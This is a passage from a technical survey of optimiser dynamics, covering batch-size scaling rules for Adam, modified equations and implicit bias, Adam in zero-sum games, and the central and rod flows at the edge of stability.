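The rest of the square-root rule failed. The best learning rate rose only about threefold as the batch size went from 1 to 1,024, instead of the predicted 32-fold. β₁ = 0.9 worked well at every batch size, although under the rule, a β₁ of 0.9 at batch size 1,024 would become 0.9999 at batch size 1.

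Marek and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which batches of 16 and 32 had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. Rescaling β₂ alone eliminated the difference. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Adam with a batch of 1 and the rescaled β₂ beat AdamW with a batch of 512 and standard settings. This comparison is weaker evidence for rescaling β₂, because they also changed the learning rate and turned off weight decay, and did not tune the baseline.

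Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, had more success with the full rule. They extended it to AdamW by also multiplying the weight decay by √κ. Because the learning rate rises by the same factor, each step shrinks the parameters κ times as much, which makes up for having κ times fewer steps. In their language-model tests, the best learning rate at one batch size carried over to others under the square-root rule, but not without it. The best weight decay also carried over, whether they rescaled only the weight decay or all the settings together. These tests support the rule as a whole but do not isolate the effect of Adam's memory.

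They also apply the SDE to longer training. With four times as much data and the same batch size, their rule halves the learning rate and divides 1 − β by four. This leaves ks² for the whole run unchanged, and the memory covers the same fraction of training as before.

The square-root rule should stop working once the batch is large enough for the mean gradient to be comparable in size to the noise. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that rescaling the learning rate, β₁, β₂ and ε together kept the loss constant up to a critical batch size. Beyond that size, the SDE approximation broke down and training became less efficient.

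Dang and colleagues compared 216 scaling rules on a language model, using batches of 128,000 to 2 million tokens and a fixed budget of 1.7 billion tokens. They trained the weight matrices with Muon and the remaining parameters with AdamW. With batches of 1 million tokens or more, the SDE-based rule did worse than leaving every setting unchanged. The best single rule across batch sizes kept both learning rates and β₁ fixed but changed β₂ to β₂^κ. This matches Marek and colleagues' treatment of both decay factors. On an image task, the best rule also kept β₁ fixed but multiplied the learning rates by √κ.

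Stability may explain why it is better not to change β₁. If the batch becomes 16 times as large and noise dominates, the square-root rule raises the learning rate s fourfold while √v falls fourfold, so s times the preconditioned sharpness rises 16-fold. Also changing β₁ from 0.9 to 0.9¹⁶ = 0.185 would lower the stability limit on that product from 38 to 2.9. Dang and colleagues likewise suggest that momentum helps with large batches by allowing larger learning rates, though they did not measure the stability limits in their sweep. With small batches, β₁ hardly matters. At a batch size of 1, Marek and colleagues found nearly the same loss for every β₁ they tried.

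Keeping β₁ fixed while changing β₂ conflicts with another recommendation, to set the two equal. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) finds that β₁ = β₂ remains a strong choice at batch sizes of 128, 256 and 512. The full token rule would preserve this equality, since it raises both factors to the same power. But the two recommendations differ too little over a fourfold range of batch sizes for this experiment to show which is better.

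*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lets the memory grow during training by setting β₂ = 1 − δ/k at step k, for a constant δ. The average then covers roughly the last k/δ steps, which is always the same fraction of the tokens seen so far, whatever the batch size. The paper also questions whether gradient noise in language data falls as 1/√B, as the square-root rule assumes. According to the paper, part of the noise comes from learning rare concepts and would not average away in larger batches, and a damping constant will probably need adjusting with batch size instead.

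## Equations corrected for a finite step size: the implicit bias of Adam

The comparisons so far began with a differential equation and measured how far the steps stray from its solution. Backward error analysis begins with the steps and looks for an equation that they follow more closely. It adds terms in s to the velocity,

θ′ = F(θ) + sF₁(θ) + s²F₂(θ) + …,

and chooses F₁, F₂ and so on to match the discrete steps to a higher order in s. The result is a modified equation. Unlike gradient flow, it contains the step size, so it can describe some of the step size's effects.

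### The correction for gradient descent

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, work out F₁ for gradient descent. To leading order θ″ = F′F, where F′ is the matrix of derivatives of F. A solution that starts at θ therefore reaches

θ + sF + s²(F₁ + ½F′F) + …

after time s. The Euler step goes to θ + sF, so the two agree up to order s³ if F₁ = −½F′F. For gradient descent F = −∇f and F′ = −H, where H is the Hessian, which gives F₁ = −½H∇f = −¼∇‖∇f‖². The modified equation is thus gradient flow on a different loss:

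θ′ = −∇(f + (s/4)‖∇f‖²).

This is the loss that Miyagawa's counter-term produces.

On the quadratic λθ²/2, each step multiplies θ by 1 − sλ. The table gives the logarithm of the size of that factor, next to the change in ln|θ| that each equation produces in the same time:

| | sλ = 0.5 | sλ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | −0.693 | −0.693, with a change of sign |
| Gradient flow | −0.5 | −1.5 |
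| With the first correction | −0.625 | −2.625 |
| With the first two corrections | −0.667 | −3.75 |

At sλ = 0.5, the first correction removes about two-thirds of the error. At sλ = 1.5, each correction makes the error larger.

Every step still uses only ∇f, so the extra term is not an additional force on the parameters. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that comparing a step with −s∇f would leave no residual. Measuring the term requires comparing the step with gradient flow over the same time. Computing that flow with smaller Euler steps would introduce an error of the same kind.

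Barrett and Dherin call the effect implicit gradient regularisation. They predict that it steers gradient descent along shallower paths to flatter minima, where test accuracy tends to be higher. Their theorem covers only the local error. The added term is zero at every minimum, sharp or flat, so it can change where training ends only by changing the path. As a control, Barrett and Dherin explicitly added the squared gradient to the loss when training an image classifier, and test accuracy rose. This shows that penalising the gradient can help, but not how much the implicit term contributes in ordinary training.

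The earlier runs on the loss ½(ab − 1)² show the path bending. For s = 0.1, solving the modified equation numerically gives a final sharpness of 4.44, which accounts for most of the difference between gradient flow (4.47) and gradient descent (4.42). For s = 0.4, where the sharpness times s starts at about 1.7, the modified equation gives 4.37 and gradient descent gives 3.65. The modified equation correctly predicts a lower sharpness than gradient flow, but greatly underestimates the reduction.

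### Why the corrections fail past sλ = 1

On the quadratic, the corrections add up to

−(sλ + (sλ)²/2 + (sλ)³/3 + …) = ln(1 − sλ),

and this series converges only for sλ below 1. Beyond that point 1 − sλ is negative, so the steps land on alternate sides of the minimum. A smooth curve in one parameter would have to pass through the minimum to follow them, but its velocity there is zero. No equation θ′ = F(θ) with a smooth, real F can take θ across.

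Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, get around this by letting θ take complex values. For sλ above 1,

ln(1 − sλ) = ln(sλ − 1) + iπ.

The term iπ turns θ by half a circle per step, which reproduces the change of sign. The real part is negative for sλ below 2 and positive above, so the equation also has the correct stability threshold. It matches gradient descent exactly on quadratics. On a small network, it tracked gradient descent better than the real-valued equations did over a few steps, but it accumulated errors later when the sharpness exceeded 2/s. Simulating it requires all the Hessian's eigenvalues and eigenvectors throughout, which takes too much computation for a large network.

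Barrett and Dherin argue that the first correction is accurate for most of the learning rates people use. This is doubtful in the sharpest directions, because full-batch training often drives the sharpness up to 2/s, twice the value at which the series stops converging.

### Memory adds its own correction

With momentum, part of each step comes from gradients at earlier positions. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, give a general way to remove this dependence by replacing every past position in the update with the current one and adding a term to correct for the difference. If the memory fades exponentially and the update is smooth enough, the new rule stays within a multiple of s² of the old one over any fixed time.

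For the heavy ball method with fixed β, the calculation is short. In the sum of past gradients that drives each step, the mean age of a gradient is β/(1 − β) steps, or 9 steps at β = 0.9. Each of those steps moved θ by about −10s∇f, so the average gradient in memory is about ∇f + 90sH∇f. This is the gradient of

f + 45s‖∇f‖².

Converting the steps into a differential equation adds another 2.5s‖∇f‖², so memory accounts for about 95% of the correction. Unlike the high-resolution momentum equations, which kept the velocity as a variable, this equation describes only θ.

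Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, prove a stronger result for exact gradients. If s is small enough, the heavy ball method converges exponentially fast to a regime in which it is exactly gradient descent on a modified loss. In continuous time, the equation with only the first correction is also a gradient flow on a modified loss, but the more accurate equations are generally not gradient flows on any loss.

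On a quadratic, their series converges if sλ is below (1 − √β)². At β = 0.9 this limit is 0.0026, although the heavy ball method remains stable up to sλ = 3.8. Above 0.0026 the iterates oscillate, and an equation for position alone can no longer describe their motion.

### Adam's correction

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, derive the modified equation for Adam. They hold β₁ and β₂ fixed as the step size s shrinks, so with exact gradients, the uncorrected equation is sign flow, apart from the effect of ε.

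We can see roughly where the correction comes from by ignoring ε and assuming that Adam has followed sign flow for a long time without any gradient component changing sign. Then j steps ago the parameters were at θ + js·sign(∇f). A gradient component that is now g was then about g + jsn, where n is the matching component of H sign(∇f). The vector H sign(∇f) is the gradient of ‖∇f‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

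At the default settings, the gradients in m have a mean age of 9 steps and those in v a mean age of 999 steps. Hence

m ≈ g + 9sn

√v ≈ |g|(1 + 999sn/g)

m/√v ≈ (g − 990sn)/|g|.

Adam therefore behaves as if the loss were

f − 990s‖∇f‖₁,

with each component of the velocity still divided by |g|. There is no further correction for the length of the steps. Sign flow moves each parameter at constant speed, so Euler's method follows it exactly until a gradient component changes sign. For gradient descent the whole correction comes from the discrete steps, and for Adam with negligible ε it comes entirely from memory.

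v gives older gradients more weight than m does. If moving a parameter downhill reduces ‖∇f‖₁, its older gradients contribute larger values to v, and the larger denominator slows that parameter down. If moving it downhill increases ‖∇f‖₁, the older gradients contribute smaller values, and the smaller denominator speeds it up. This biases Adam against reducing the norm, although the norm can still fall during training.

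The full-batch equation of Cattaneo and colleagues also includes ε, which they place inside the square root. Once the effect of the start has faded, it is

θᵢ′ = −(∂ᵢf + cᵢ)/√((∂ᵢf)² + ε),

cᵢ = (s/2)[(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁) − ((1 + β₂)/(1 − β₂)) · (∂ᵢf)²/((∂ᵢf)² + ε)] ∂ᵢ‖∇f‖₁,ε.

Here ‖∇f‖₁,ε is the perturbed one-norm, the sum of √((∂ᵢf)² + ε) over all parameters. The theorem assumes that the loss on each batch has continuous, bounded partial derivatives up to fourth order. For any fixed time T, the solution stays within Cs² of Adam's iterates at every step up to T. The constant C depends on T, β₁, β₂ and ε, and grows without limit as ε goes to zero. For the usual denominator √v + ε, the proof also needs the assumption that no gradient component comes close to zero, which is expected to hold only early in training.

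If every gradient component is much larger than √ε, the correction depends only on the difference between the mean ages:

| β₁ | β₂ | Mean age in m (steps) | Mean age in v (steps) | Coefficient of ‖∇f‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 9 | 999 | −990s |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 99 | 999 | −900s |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 9 | 19 | −10s |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 19 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 19 | 11.5 | +7.5s |

These are long-run values. Early in training, v contains no very old gradients, so at the default settings the coefficient is about −40s after 100 steps and −408s after 1,000.

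The sign of the bracket can change late in training. When a gradient component is far below √ε, v barely affects the denominator, so only the memory in m matters. Adam then resembles gradient descent with momentum and penalises the squared gradient. At the default β₁ and β₂, with ε = 10⁻⁸ inside the square root, the bracket becomes positive once a gradient component falls below about 10⁻⁵.

### When the correction is as large as the velocity

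At s = 0.001, the coefficient −990s is −0.99. Whether that is small depends on how far the parameters have to travel before the gradient changes appreciably. On the quadratic λθ²/2, the corrected equation for positive θ, ignoring ε, is

θ′ = −1 + 0.99/θ,

whatever the curvature λ. One can check it against the finite-memory Adam equation, which keeps v as a variable. Suppose that the run began much further out. At θ = 10 the Adam equation gives a speed of about 0.91, the corrected equation gives 0.90, and sign flow gives 1. The correction works well there.

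At θ = 1, however, the Adam equation still gives a speed of about 0.56, while the corrected equation gives only 0.01. The corrected equation has a resting point at about θ = 0.99, below which it moves θ away from the minimum. This is an artefact of expanding in s when a parameter can travel about one unit within v's memory. The theorem still holds because its constant can be very large. The resting point moves to about θ = 0.0099 when s = 0.00001, and is at about 0.01 when β₂ = 0.95 and s = 0.001.

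The corrected equation gives the correct direction of the memory effect at the default settings, but the size it gives is unreliable wherever the gradient changes a lot within a thousand steps.

### Experiments with full-batch Adam

As a first check, Cattaneo and colleagues trained a small network on the first 10,000 MNIST images for 100 epochs, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁶. They measured the largest difference in any weight between Adam and its approximations, and the trajectories stayed close. The test used a discrete rule without memory instead of solving the differential equation. The result supports the memory correction at a β₂ where the correction is fairly small.

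They then trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 using full-batch Adam with s = 0.0001 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The runs lasted at least two to three thousand epochs, until the network classified the training images almost perfectly. With β₁ fixed at 0.99, raising β₂ increased the perturbed one-norm and lowered test accuracy, averaged over five random starts. With β₂ fixed at 0.999, raising β₁ reduced the norm and improved test accuracy, averaged over three random starts. A simpler convolutional network and a vision transformer with six blocks showed the same trends.

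The trends in the norm have the sign the equation predicts. At β₁ = 0.99 and this learning rate, the coefficient changes from 0 at β₂ = 0.99 to −0.09 at β₂ = 0.999. But the experiments don't isolate the correction, since changing β₁ or β₂ also changes Adam's stability and oscillations. Cattaneo and colleagues kept β₁ and β₂ fairly close together to reduce large spikes in the loss, which a smooth equation is unlikely to describe. They also acknowledge that large-batch training often reaches the edge of stability, where their bounds on the derivatives may fail.

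The link to test accuracy is more speculative. If every parameter may move by up to a small distance r, the loss can rise by about r‖∇f‖₁, so the norm is a rough measure of sharpness. Cattaneo and colleagues suggest that Adam's bias against reducing this norm may help explain reports that adaptive methods generalise worse than plain gradient descent. They call the evidence linking sharpness to generalisation unclear. Adam also often outperforms stochastic gradient descent on transformers. They suggest that language models may spend a long time near solutions that fit the data, where the effect disappears, but they consider this explanation incomplete.

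Cattaneo and Shigida make a similar suggestion about Lion, an optimiser found by automated search. Lion moves each parameter according to the sign of a mixture of current and past gradients. A small change in the mixture usually leaves its sign the same, so the memory correction almost vanishes. In their paper on memory, they propose this as a partial explanation for benchmark results in which Lion generalised better than AdamW. Their theorem proves that the corrections differ, but it doesn't show that this difference affects generalisation.

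### Random batches can reverse the effect of β₂

Batch noise adds further terms. For stochastic gradient descent, *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), cited by Cattaneo and colleagues, shows that the position after one epoch, averaged over all orders of the batches, is close to the solution of gradient flow on f plus s/4 times the mean squared length of the batch gradients. The noise therefore adds a penalty on the variance of the gradient.

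Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, find that noise can reverse Adam's preference. The relevant scale is

B = (total variance of the single-example gradients)/‖∇f‖².

With β₁ = 0.9, raising β₂ strengthens the bias against reducing ‖∇f‖₁ when the batch is much larger than 2B, and favours a smaller norm when the batch is much smaller than 2B. With β₂ fixed at 0.999, the effect of raising β₁ reverses near a batch size of B. The recommendation is to set β₁ = β₂ for large batches and to keep β₁ well below β₂, as in the default settings, for small ones.

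To get these results, they keep only terms up to second order in the noise, replace the noise ratios of individual parameters with a single average, and drop one term on heuristic grounds. They therefore present the results as predictions of direction, not of the best values.

Two experiments fit the predictions. In a small transformer trained on WikiText-2 until it overfitted, a larger β₂ mostly improved the best validation perplexity at small batch sizes, and the trend gradually reversed as the batch grew. In a Llama-3 model with 280 million parameters, trained on about 25 billion tokens, the trends in loss, sharpness and gradient norm also reversed between a small and a large batch. The advice for small batches agrees with that of Marek and colleagues, but they explained the benefit of a high β₂ by the number of tokens in Adam's memory, so the agreement doesn't show which mechanism is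 responsible.

Noise can also bias Adam toward some minima over others. The full-batch term cannot do this directly because it is zero at every minimum. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) studies training near a connected set of minima, with noise from random label errors. With ε = 0, Adam can settle only where the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries is stationary along the set.

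### Adam in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, one player chooses x to make f(x, y) small and the other chooses y to make it large. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have this structure, with a generator that produces images and a discriminator trained to tell them from real ones. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, derive the modified equations for two players who both use Adam.

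Write p and q for the gradients of f with respect to x and y, and let c be the mean age of the gradients in m minus that in v. When ε is negligible, the equations are

x′ = −[p + sc ∂N/∂x]/|p|

y′ = [q + sc ∂N/∂y]/|q|,

where N = ‖p‖₁ − ‖q‖₁ and the divisions act on each coordinate separately. For smooth games with bounded derivatives up to fourth order, Feng and colleagues prove a local error of order s³ once enough steps have passed for the start to fade. At the default settings, their formula puts this at about 13,800 steps.

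They also analyse convergence near a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain by a small change. There the gradients are much smaller than √ε, so Adam's denominators are nearly constant. If interaction between the players dominates, the parameters spiral around the equilibrium. Take

f = ½x² + 10xy − ½y²,

whose equilibrium is at zero. From their exact condition for the discrete algorithm, the largest stable learning rate is 0.0198√ε at β₁ = 0 and 0.00105√ε at β₁ = 0.9. Momentum lowers the limit by a factor of about 19, whereas in minimisation it raises the limit by a factor of 19. A negative momentum of β₁ = −0.5 raises the limit to 0.055√ε.

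In this game the uncorrected equation converges for every s, while the corrected one predicts both limits to within about 2%. At the limit for β₁ = 0, one turn around the equilibrium takes about 32 steps, so a smooth curve can follow the motion, although it couldn't follow jumps across a minimum. With f = xy alone, nothing draws the players towards the equilibrium, and Feng and colleagues prove that Adam then diverges for every choice of s, β₁, β₂ and ε.

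The implicit bias can also change direction. If c is positive, the x-player's correction tends to reduce ‖p‖₁, but the y-player's tends to increase it. The y-player has more influence on ‖p‖₁ if the mixed second derivatives of f are much larger than the others. In that case, lowering β₁ and raising β₂, which makes c more negative, should lead to smaller gradients, whereas in minimisation it favours larger ones.

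Feng and colleagues call this a thesis and do not prove it. They tested it by training GANs on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10, with a learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 64. They varied β₁ while holding β₂ at 0.9, and varied β₂ while holding β₁ at 0. Lowering β₁ and raising β₂ each reduced the average gradient norm, in both residual and plain convolutional networks. Runs with smaller gradients also tended to have higher Inception Scores, a measure of image quality. The gradient measurements support the predicted reversal, but the higher scores could also come from more stable training, since β₁ affects stability as well as gradient size.

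## Neural networks at practical step sizes: the edge of stability

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges once the sharpness λ exceeds 2/s. When people train a neural network on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness usually rises to this threshold and then hovers around it. The parameters jump back and forth along the sharpest directions, but training doesn't diverge, and the loss keeps falling over the long run. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) gave this regime its name.

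Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10 with s = 0.01, so the stability threshold was 200. The sharpness climbed from the start, a tendency called progressive sharpening that nobody has fully explained. Around step 2,900 it passed 200. Movements along the top eigenvector of the Hessian then changed sign at every step and grew, as they would on a quadratic, until the training loss went up. The sharpness then suddenly dropped below 200, the oscillation shrank, and the sharpness began to climb again. This cycle kept repeating. Around step 3,600 a second eigenvalue reached 200, and the parameters began to oscillate in two directions at once.

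Gradient flow has no stability threshold, so it does not go through this cycle. Its sharpness usually keeps rising past 2/s.

### Why oscillation lowers the sharpness

A quadratic approximation explains why the oscillation starts but not why it stops, because the curvature of a quadratic never changes. Cohen and colleagues credit the explanation of why it stops to Damian, Nichani and Lee, who expanded the loss to third order in 2023.

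Suppose that the parameters are at θ̄ + xu, where u is the top eigenvector at θ̄ and x is the current displacement. The gradient there is

∇f(θ̄ + xu) = ∇f(θ̄) + xλu + ½x²∇λ(θ̄) + …

The term xλu changes sign with x, so it drives the oscillation and averages out over two steps. The term ½x²∇λ has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so it does not average out. Each step therefore includes a small step of gradient descent on the sharpness, whose size grows with x². When the sharpness exceeds 2/s, x grows, and a large x pushes the sharpness back down. This negative feedback is called self-stabilisation.

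A loss with two parameters has the same feedback:

f(x, y) = ½yx² + ½(y − 220)².

Along the line x = 0 the sharpness is y, and there is a minimum at y = 220. Gradient flow from x = 1 and y = 150 goes to that minimum. Gradient descent with s = 0.01 follows

x → (1 − 0.01y)x

y → y + 0.01(220 − y − ½x²).

While y is below 200, x shrinks to almost nothing. Once y is above 200, x grows, but it starts from such a small value that y reaches about 218 before x is large enough to affect it noticeably. The term ½x² then drives y down to about 180. Later swings are smaller, and the run settles into a cycle with y = 200 and x alternating between 6.3 and −6.3. It never reaches the minimum, because the sharpness there, 220, is too high for this step size.

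### The central flow

With several unstable directions, the individual oscillations interact and are often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues therefore model only the average path. Averaging the expansion over the oscillation removes the term in x and leaves the term in x². If σ² is the average of x², the central flow for one unstable direction is

θ′ = −∇f(θ) − ½σ²∇λ(θ).

The size of σ² is still unknown. Cohen and colleagues find it from the observation that the sharpness stays near 2/s. By the chain rule, the sharpness changes along the flow at the rate

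λ′ = −∇λ · ∇f − ½σ²‖∇λ‖².

Here −∇λ · ∇f is the rate of progressive sharpening. If it is positive, only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness constant:

σ² = −2(∇λ · ∇f)/‖∇λ‖².

In the two-parameter example, at x = 0 and y = 200, ∇λ has length 1 and points along y, and −∇λ · ∇f = 20. The formula gives σ² = 40, which is exactly the value of x² on the cycle.

If several eigenvalues are at 2/s, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ², and the added term becomes ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩, where ⟨H, Σ⟩ is the sum of the entrywise products of the two matrices. Three conditions determine Σ: no eigenvalue of the Hessian may rise above 2/s, the oscillation may occur only in directions whose eigenvalue equals 2/s, and no direction may have a negative variance. If every eigenvalue is below 2/s, Σ is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow.

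The central flow also separates two losses that a training curve mixes together. The iterates sit on the walls of a valley, while the average path runs near its floor. For one direction, the average loss of the iterates is about

f(θ) + σ²/s,

with f evaluated on the central flow. In the example, the loss at the centre of the cycle is 200, but each iterate has a loss of 4,200. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss along the central flow never rises, even though the loss of the iterates often does. Holding the sharpness at 2/s has a price, since the loss along the central flow falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point.

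### How well the central flow predicts training

The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Cohen and colleagues tested six architectures: a convolutional network, a ResNet, a vision transformer, an LSTM, a sequence transformer and a Mamba model. They trained the image networks on part of CIFAR-10 and the sequence models on a synthetic sorting task, with both squared loss and cross-entropy. They ran the optimiser and the flow side by side from the same starting point.

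Gradient descent generally stayed close to the central flow in parameter space but moved far from gradient flow. The central flow's predicted loss curves closely followed the smoothed training curves at several learning rates. The flow also predicted the variance σ² of the oscillation in each unstable direction. This is a demanding test because σ² is computed from the derivatives of the loss at the flow's current position, without being fitted to the data.

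The modified equation, which adds (s/4)‖∇f‖² to the loss, did much worse. Cohen and colleagues found that it improved slightly on gradient flow while training was stable but failed at the edge of stability, where most of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow arises. The two-parameter example shows why it fails. On the line x = 0, the equation has no oscillation to hold y at 200, so the extra term only makes y approach 220 slightly faster. The complex-valued equation of Rosca and colleagues can oscillate, but Cohen and colleagues report that it can't track the long-term path either.

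The central flow's error grows with the learning rate. In one test on a convolutional network, the flow still matched the loss curve at the largest learning rate, but its output on a test image differed visibly from the trained network's. Very large learning rates can make real training diverge partway through, which never happens to the central flow. Large spikes and strong higher-order terms in the loss also cause errors, and both are more common with cross-entropy than with squared loss. The approximation often fails for activations with a kink, such as the rectified linear unit.

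### Adam's threshold

Adam changes its denominator at every step, so it isn't obvious that a fixed threshold applies to it. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) studied "frozen Adam", which keeps v fixed at its value from some moment in training. On a quadratic, frozen Adam's threshold for the preconditioned sharpness is (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)s), or 38/s at β₁ = 0.9. Real Adam might have nearly the same threshold, because v changes little over a short stretch of training.

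In full-batch Adam training of a fully connected network on CIFAR-10, the preconditioned sharpness rose to the predicted value and stayed there, both at every learning rate tested and when β₁ was varied. Agreement was expected to be worst at β₂ = 0.9, where v mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients, but the prediction held there too. It also held for a convolutional network and for two wide ResNets, one with batch normalisation and one without. For seven other adaptive methods, including AdamW, RMSProp, AdaGrad and Adafactor, the preconditioned sharpness settled at or just above each method's own threshold. At extremely small learning rates, however, Adam's preconditioned sharpness sometimes levelled off below the threshold.

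Adam can stabilise itself through its denominators, which gradient descent lacks. Oscillation raises v, as on the two-point cycle, and a larger v lowers the preconditioned sharpness even if the loss is as sharp as before. The ordinary sharpness can therefore keep rising, and in these experiments it usually did. With frozen Adam, it mostly stopped rising at the edge of stability, so the continued rise depends on v changing. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues infer that Adam can reach sharp regions that gradient descent cannot enter, especially when s or β₂ is small.

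They add that earlier differential-equation models of Adam cannot explain this instability. In the Adam equation, v averages the squared gradient along a smooth path. This average excludes the large gradients that come from jumping across the valley, so v is too small to hold the preconditioned sharpness at the threshold.

### A central flow for RMSProp

RMSProp is Adam without momentum, so its threshold is 2/s. To build its central flow, Cohen and colleagues also average the squared gradient over the oscillation. Near the average path the oscillating part of the gradient is H times the displacement, which adds the diagonal of HΣH to the squared gradient. On the clock t = ks, leaving out ε, the equations are

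θ′ = −(∇f + ½∇⟨H, Σ⟩)/√v

v′ = [(1 − β₂)/s]((∇f)² + diag(HΣH) − v).

Cohen and colleagues also divide the rate of v by β₂, which matters only if β₂ is small. The same three conditions determine Σ, with the preconditioned sharpness in place of the sharpness.

The one-parameter quadratic λθ²/2 provides a check. Its curvature is constant, so only v can keep the preconditioned sharpness at 2/s, which requires √v = λs/2. At θ = 0, the equation for v then gives λ²σ² = λ²s²/4, so σ = s/2. This is the two-point cycle between s/2 and −s/2 that the ordinary RMSProp equation does not capture.

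The flow also helps to explain what RMSProp adapts to. In a simplified version with a single v for all parameters, the effective step s/√v at the edge of stability is 2/λ on average, the largest step that gradient descent could stably take at that point. The learning rate s does not appear in this average because doubling s makes the oscillations larger until √v has doubled too. The oscillations bring the step size close to 2/λ with one gradient per step, without the extra work of computing λ each time.

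With a separate v for each parameter, v often settles at a value that depends only on the current θ. Cohen and colleagues prove that this value solves an optimisation problem. Write pᵢ = √vᵢ/s for the inverse of each parameter's effective step. The solution minimises

Σᵢ [pᵢ + (∂ᵢf)²/(s²pᵢ)]

among all the choices that keep the steps stable. Minimising the sum of the pᵢ makes the steps as large as stability allows, in the sense of their harmonic mean. The other term favours smaller steps and so slows training down, but its influence falls as 1/s². RMSProp thus uses information about the Hessian, though it only ever computes gradients.

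The central flow for RMSProp predicts loss curves well, but it tracks the parameters somewhat less accurately than the central flow for gradient descent does. Cohen and colleagues expect it to fail when β₂ is close to zero, because v then changes too quickly for the stability argument to hold.

### Rod flow

The central flow averages out both the jumps from step to step and the slower rise and fall of their size. Rod flow averages out only the jumps. It describes two consecutive iterates as the ends of a rod, with midpoint θ̄ and half-length vector δ. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, write it for gradient descent with the mean ḡ of the gradients at θ̄ + δ and θ̄ − δ, and half their difference, Δ:

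θ̄′ = −ḡ

δ′ = Δ − (2/s)δ.

For a short rod, Δ is about Hδ, so δ shrinks in directions where the curvature is below 2/s and grows where it is above. A long rod has ends high on the valley walls, and the mean gradient there contains the push towards lower sharpness. On the two-parameter loss, with δ pointing along x and having length r, the equations become

r′ = (y − 200)r

y′ = 220 − y − ½r².

They settle at y = 200 and r² = 40, which are again the values for the exact cycle. Before settling, y and r oscillate around these values about once every 100 steps. The central flow reaches y = 200 without oscillating and stays there.

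Regis and Chewi derive both flows from one function of two points, the edge coupling, which Litman introduced earlier in 2026:

A(θ, φ) = f(θ) + f(φ) − ‖θ − φ‖²/(2s).

Setting the gradient of the edge coupling with respect to θ to zero gives φ = θ − s∇f(θ), a gradient descent step from θ to φ. Setting its gradient with respect to φ to zero gives θ = φ − s∇f(φ), the step back. The critical points of the edge coupling are therefore the fixed points and two-point cycles of gradient descent, just as the critical points of the loss are the fixed points. Rod flow descends the edge coupling in the midpoint of θ and φ and ascends it in δ. The central flow replaces the loss with a quadratic around the midpoint and treats the oscillation as what keeps the sharpness from exceeding 2/s.

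The two flows should therefore agree on average, and Regis and Chewi checked this in a small network with one unstable direction. Averaged over each rise and fall of the oscillation, the squared amplitude was within 0.3% of the central flow's formula for σ² for gradient descent and within 3% for rod flow.

### Rounding error and the noise floor

Rod flow needs an extra ingredient because δ decays exponentially in the sharp directions while training is stable. With s = 0.01 and a sharpness of 190, each step multiplies the size of δ by 0.9, so 1,000 steps shrink it by a factor of about 10⁴⁶. If the sharpness then rises to 202, δ grows by only 2% per step and takes about 5,300 steps to return to its original size. In that time, the sharpness would climb far past the stability threshold of 2/s = 200.

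Real training recovers sooner because of rounding. In Regis and Chewi's runs, storing the parameters in single precision kept the oscillation at roughly 10⁻⁸. Growing from there by 2% per step, the oscillation takes about 930 steps to reach 1. When they repeated a run in double precision, the oscillation fell about eight orders of magnitude lower and self-stabilisation began later, as expected. They therefore give rod flow a noise floor, a minimum oscillation calculated from a model of the rounding errors. Without it, rod flow recovered too late.

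So the point when training starts to self-stabilise depends partly on the number format, which isn't part of the loss or the update rule. The central flow avoids this dependence because it includes the right amount of oscillation as soon as the sharpness reaches 2/s. This causes a small error just after the crossing, because real gradient descent hasn't started to oscillate visibly by then.

### Several sharp directions

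A rod points in only one direction at a time, even when several eigenvalues are at the threshold. Regis and Chewi found that in this case it swings back and forth among the sharp directions. With two or three sharp directions, the rod's oscillation, averaged over about 250 steps, closely matched the covariance matrix of the central flow for all six optimisers they tested, including Adam.

The error still grows as more directions become sharp. In a long run of gradient descent on a small fully connected network, the distance between the flows and the iterates rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and about twofold when a third did. Even then, both flows stayed more than ten times closer to the iterates than gradient flow did. Regis and Chewi did not report the same measurement for Adam. A longer run or a larger network might also produce many more than three sharp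 directions, which is a reason for caution about long-range predictions.

### Both flows for Adam and AdamW

For Adam, the momentum oscillates as well as the parameters. Regis and Chewi give it a half-difference of its own, δₘ. Leaving out bias correction, their rod flow is

θ̄′ = −(β₁m̄ + (1 − β₁)ḡ)/(√v + ε)

m̄′ = [(1 − β₁)/s](ḡ − m̄)

v′ = [(1 − β₂)/s](ḡ² + Δ² − v)

δ′ = (β₁δₘ + (1 − β₁)Δ)/(√v + ε) − (2/s)δ

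δₘ′ = −(1/s)[(1 + β₁)δₘ + (1 − β₁)Δ].

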